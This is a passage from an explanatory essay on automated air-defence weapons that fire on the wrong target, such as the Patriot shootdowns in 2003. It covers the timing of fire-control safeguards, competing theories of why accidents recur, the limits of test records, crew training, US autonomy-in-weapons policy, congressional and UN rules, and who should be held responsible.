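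| Holding fire when the link fails | No; the link is working | None |
| Abort in flight | Only if someone acts within 15 seconds | None |
| Permission from a higher headquarters | Yes, unless the controller also believes the track | 45 seconds |

The warning, the separate consent and the second radar together take 12 of the 25 seconds available. Permission from a higher headquarters takes 20 seconds longer than the battery has, so requiring it would in effect forbid the battery to fire at a real missile. If a faster missile left only 10 seconds, the battery would have time for the warning and one of the two 5-second checks, but not both checks.

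The warning and the second radar work well together because they catch different mistakes, the officer's and the computer's. If the officer reads the warning nine times in ten and the second radar exposes the false track eight times in ten, both fail once in 50 times (0.1 × 0.2). This holds only if the failures are independent. Near Karbala, two batteries reported a missile that did not exist, and their reports might have satisfied a rule requiring two radars to agree.

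Requiring separate consent can also create the opposite gap, in which the battery doesn't fire when the officer intends it to. Suppose the missile is real, and an officer who learned the old system sends "prepare to fire" expecting a launch. The launchers become ready, but nothing fires until someone answers a question on the battery's screen. Answering takes 5 seconds, so if the question goes unnoticed for more than 20 seconds, the battery loses its chance to fire.

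## Testing, training and approval

Every design change makes work for trainers, testers and the officials who approve the weapon. An officer who learned the old meaning of "prepare to fire" has to learn the new one, and testers have to find out before a war whether the altered battery behaves as its designers expect. Where the three groups should put most of their effort depends on why these accidents keep happening, which researchers disagree about.

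### Three explanations for recurring accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means each step follows the last too quickly for people to work out what is going wrong. Better management cannot solve this, because tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. The remedy is to simplify the system, build in delays, or do without it where the stakes are too high. An army that accepted the theory would not allow automatic fire in crowded airspace, however good its crews were.

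Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* reply that some organisations run complex, dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who popularised this research, described the habits these organisations share. Staff treat small failures as warnings and distrust simple explanations. In an emergency, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank. The remedy is to build expert crews willing to question both the machine and their superiors.

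In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause of such gaps in how armed forces buy software, years before they use it. Under the "waterfall" method, a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Users see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves faults that users would have spotted, and makes the faults they do report hard to correct. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding recommends involving operators from the start and revising the software in short cycles.

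| Explanation | What usually goes wrong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw | Accidents that trace back to a single, well-known fault |
| High-reliability organisations | The crew lacks expertise, or nobody acts on warnings | Expert crews that have as many accidents as novices with the same equipment |
| Software procurement | Users could have reported the fault before fielding, or did report it | Software built with its users that fails just as often |

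The explanations also differ on whether extra safeguards help. Perrow's theory implies that each safeguard adds complexity and may itself cause accidents. The standby measure that preceded the F/A-18 loss in 2003 is a good example, because it meant that an ordinary command could launch missiles.

### Ding's four cases

Ding looks for accidents that only the procurement explanation predicts. These would involve known faults that came from how the software was developed, did not make the system more complex, and would have remained even with better training.

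The fault on USS Vincennes was that it had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had argued for one, recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then met the developers once, for a few hours. He also admitted that managers had some valid objections to the indicator, including limited screen space, the risk of overloading operators and the radar's imprecise measurement of height. His supervisor said the Navy had never asked for it. Earlier contact with sailors might have led to a request, but it would not have removed the technical objections.

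Ding counts three Patriot incidents in 2003. Besides the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 on 25 March, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Tornado case supports Ding best. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The F/A-18 case fits Perrow better, as Ding accepts, because developers could hardly have predicted the false tracks that appeared when several radars operated close together.

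The third case is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned sharply into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let several stations take control and removed some built-in safeguards. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists when it modernised the system, and crews later told the Navy that they overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles to touch screens. The case fits poorly with the high-reliability account, in which an experienced operator's freedom to bypass procedures is a strength, because here the bypass made the ship less safe. But investigators also found that the crew was exhausted and poorly trained, as that account would predict.

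Ding's last case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with their users. The number of flights overloaded the program, and Kessel Run repaired it within 12 hours using feedback from users.

The comparison is weaker than the individual cases. The Pentagon bought most of its software by the waterfall method for decades, so many systems built that way never had such an accident, and the method cannot explain why these ones did. Kabul was a single mission, as Ding acknowledges, and the software did not aim weapons. Ding also notes that a failure there would have had different consequences.

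The Gettysburg shootdown, which Ding does not cover, fits all three explanations. The Navy knew about the IFF and data link faults, the ship had practised little with its group, and several unrelated problems occurred on the same night. Ding's argument is still the most practical starting point for reform, because a military can list and correct its known faults without first deciding whether accidents are inevitable.

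### What a clean test record proves

Testers face a statistical problem with rare errors. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon makes a particular mistake in one trial. The chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a mistake, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out an average of one mistake per 100 encounters.

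A test of 300 trials gives weak assurance when many friendly aircraft are flying. Over Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000 if each sortie counts as one trial. At that rate, 300 trials would have had only about a 1.5% chance of producing a shootdown. A 95% chance would take about 60,000 trials, more than any army can afford to run live with crews and aircraft.

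The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, but testers often repeat a few scenarios. If they run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the upper bound is about 26%. Failures also come in clusters in battle, because one broken receiver or misaligned launcher affects every track until someone notices.

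Repeating the same tests does not correct for the differences between a test range and a battlefield. A test with one battery cannot reveal false tracks that appear only when several batteries are close together. Enemies also look for situations that the testers left out. A software update may introduce new faults, so earlier successful tests no longer fully apply.

Crews also behave differently in tests. An investigation by congressional auditors, which Ding cites, found that crews in Aegis tests could predict roughly where and when threats would appear and what type they would be. For instance, when aircraft left the test area, crews knew that an attack was about to begin. The auditors published their findings three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but they had done their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot explain the criticism.

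Simulation can supply millions of trials, but only of the faults that its designers included, and Patriot's simulators left out IFF for years.

Testers learn more by searching for failures than by counting successes. If a system misjudges one friendly aircraft in ten when the transponder is dead and two radars interfere, 30 trials under exactly those conditions have a 96% chance of exposing the fault, while 30 trials in clear conditions would probably miss it. It is hard to know which conditions to try, but pilots and operators who have had close calls are good people to ask. Someone must then act on the results. Tests before the war had already revealed the problem with anti-radiation missiles, but the Tornado's crew were still killed.

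### Training after 2003

The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. An Army Research Laboratory team that included Hawley began looking for remedies in 2004.

Hawley described the results in Armed Forces Journal. The team recommended giving operators effective control over engagements and reconsidering how much expertise they need. It chose the word "expertise" over "training" because a soldier can finish a course and still be unable to reason about an unfamiliar situation. Expertise takes several years of practice on realistic problems, with guidance from people who already do the job well.

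The team then built a demonstration course with the Army's air defence school. Expert instructors led soldiers from a working Patriot unit through "deliberate practice", in which trainees repeatedly attempt tasks just beyond their ability and receive detailed correction. Hawley reports that the course did well on every measure the team had set. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team judged its own course and Hawley gives no figures for how often graduates caught a misclassified aircraft.

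The Army adopted the easier half of the proposal, allowing units to acquire the separate training equipment. By 2011 it had made little progress on reorganising instruction around deliberate practice, which the team considered more important. Crews often arrived at the Army's advanced training facility needing extensive remedial work before they could use it.

The Army's personnel system made matters worse by moving people too often. If, for example, a soldier needs three years at the console to become competent and stays for four, only about a quarter of a unit's operators will be competent at any time. If everyone leaves after three years, none will be, and better lessons cannot make up for that.

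The team also found that each design change altered how crews used the system, so even a control such as Weapon Safe, which requires explicit consent to fire, needed its own training. Without that training, an army may get little benefit from the safeguards it buys.

Before the Gettysburg shootdown, the ships and aircraft had barely worked together, and equipment failed without warning. A crew can do well in its own simulator without practising how to handle either problem, so retraining has to address more than the skill of one ship's watch teams. A more demanding exercise would involve the whole carrier group, change the flight plan late, and switch off part of the IFF display without telling anyone. The useful measure would be how many crews notice the fault before they fire.

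### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the source of the definitions used earlier, also sets US policy on testing and approval. Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires a weapon to stop or request input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to directly banning intent gaps, but it works only if someone has turned the intention into limits the weapon can measure.

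The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that safety features still work after software changes. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, its sponsors must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and lawyers must review each weapon. The directive sets no numerical limit on the failure rate, so officials have to decide how many failure-free trials are enough.

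Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, mission or environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process if there is an urgent military need.

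Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including purely semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks. The defensive exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which probably includes crewed aircraft. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, the systems with the longest public record of hitting the wrong target, all seem to fit this exemption in their usual roles and so do not need senior review.

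There are reasons to exempt defensive weapons from senior review. They protect people who may have only seconds to live, their crews stay nearby, and they still go through the ordinary buying process, with its own tests and legal review. Sending every Patriot update to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials might also delay corrections. But the exemption is based on the weapon's purpose, while the risk to a friendly pilot depends more on how crowded the sky is. A narrower exemption could require senior review when a defensive system will fire automatically where friendly or civilian aircraft regularly fly.

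The directive does not cover mines or unarmed vehicles, so it would exclude the CAPTOR mine and, if they carried no weapons, the Navy's colliding drone boats.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement and sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. That flexibility makes sense for a policy covering both torpedoes and drone swarms, but it makes violations hard to prove.

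Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that some Pentagon AI projects do not closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The watchdog's survey included target recognition projects.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive had passed by late September 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have become public since, so the 2023 version is still the best available guide to the rules.

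The order tells agencies to speed up the use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, but it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct, and for standard methods of testing them within 120 days. A revision could satisfy both aims by reducing paperwork while keeping the tests, or it could save time by testing less.

Just Security calls for the new text to set tighter limits on target groups and to cover AI that plans operations or recommends targets before any weapon is involved. The second change would close a gap. If software produces a target list and an officer approves it in a few seconds, the missile that follows is formally semi-autonomous, even though a machine did most of the choosing.

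### Congress and the Pentagon

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, a fail-safe return to manual control, enough monitoring data for the operator, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

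Its most useful proposal for these problems is a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could then begin to count the mistakes that operators catch, if crews could report near misses without fear of punishment.

The committee's draft would give the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, the job of checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the testing rule and accepted the cut, the office would have to do more checks with far fewer people. The rest of Congress could still change the draft.

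Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also pressing for speed. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, he told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Delay can allow a drone to kill people, but an official who knows that every refusal goes on record has a reason to approve doubtful requests. A matching record of mistaken engagements, like the one the Senate draft proposes, would make the harm from those mistakes equally visible.

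Hegseth also plans a single four-star headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise the command, although according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes.

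The memo also calls for the services to be given directions on career fields in robotics. Letting soldiers stay in such jobs for years would address Hawley's complaint about constant turnover, at least for drone units. It would do little for Patriot crews unless the Army treated them the same way. The command's official mission includes building large numbers of affordable systems quickly. The command's effect on safety will depend on whether its commander also gets responsibility for training standards and incident data.

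### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about how to define an autonomous weapon.

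The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Much of the argument is over what standard of human control to require. The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain uses both kinds of wording, with "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" through suitable human involvement in another.

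The wording of a requirement for human control matters less than the tests used to apply it. A Patriot officer with ten seconds to decide and one mislabelled track could count as a human in control under any of these phrases. A treaty would restrain such arrangements only if it also specified what the operator must know, how long they must have, and where the weapon may fire by itself. Governments with advanced air defences have reason to resist this detail because it would restrict weapons they already depend on.

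### Who should answer for an unintended engagement

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, which Hawley dismissed as hindsight bias, a well-established effect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, including a 19th-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and told some of them how the events had ended. People who knew an ending judged it more likely than those who did not, and they considered the facts pointing to it more relevant.

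Everyone on the board knew that the track was a friendly jet, so the signs that it was an aircraft would have stood out to them. A fairer test is what another competent officer would have done with the same training, information and time. Few would have stopped the missiles. The order to ready the launchers is easier to criticise, because checking the batteries' mode beforehand might have taken only one question. But if many Patriot soldiers did not understand their system's settings, as the Army's own information paper suggests, reprimanding one officer would have left the others just as likely to make the same mistake.

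The case for holding operators responsible is that they are often the last people who can prevent a death, and that people usually take more care over decisions they expect to explain. An operator who ignores clear evidence or fires without permission should be held accountable. If Iran's account is right, the Iranian operator who fired at flight 752 broke a direct procedural rule.

Blaming operators is unfair when they had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Punishment also makes crews hide close calls. Military aviation therefore runs separate safety and disciplinary inquiries, so that witnesses can speak frankly to the safety investigators.

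Commanders decide on the mode, the airspace and the rules of engagement, often hours before anyone fires, so they can prevent errors that an operator has no time to catch. This is a strong reason to hold them to a higher standard, but criminal law is poorly suited to doing so. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but an honest mistake is usually not a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. Removal from command, as happened to the captain of USS Gettysburg, doesn't require a crime, but it can still be unjust if senior officers sent the ship out with faults they had failed to explain.

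Developers usually escape attention. Ding notes that after the McCain collision the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while nobody responsible for the steering software faced consequences. Boards of inquiry tend to consist of military operators, who may be reluctant to criticise senior procurement officials. American courts offer little alternative. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims. The United States later paid the victims' families about $62 million without accepting legal liability, and the payment did not require anyone to settle which individual was at fault.

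Contractors can reply that they built what the armed forces ordered. That is a good defence only if they warned the buyer about known dangers. It also moves part of the responsibility to the officials who wrote the requirements and accepted the product. The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", but the people who specify, write and approve the software can also bear responsibility.

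Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they know what the system displayed, which settings were active and why it chose the target. In the F/A-18 case, reportedly none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of target selection would make it easier to tell whether an officer was careless or the screen was misleading, provided someone checks that the recorders are on.
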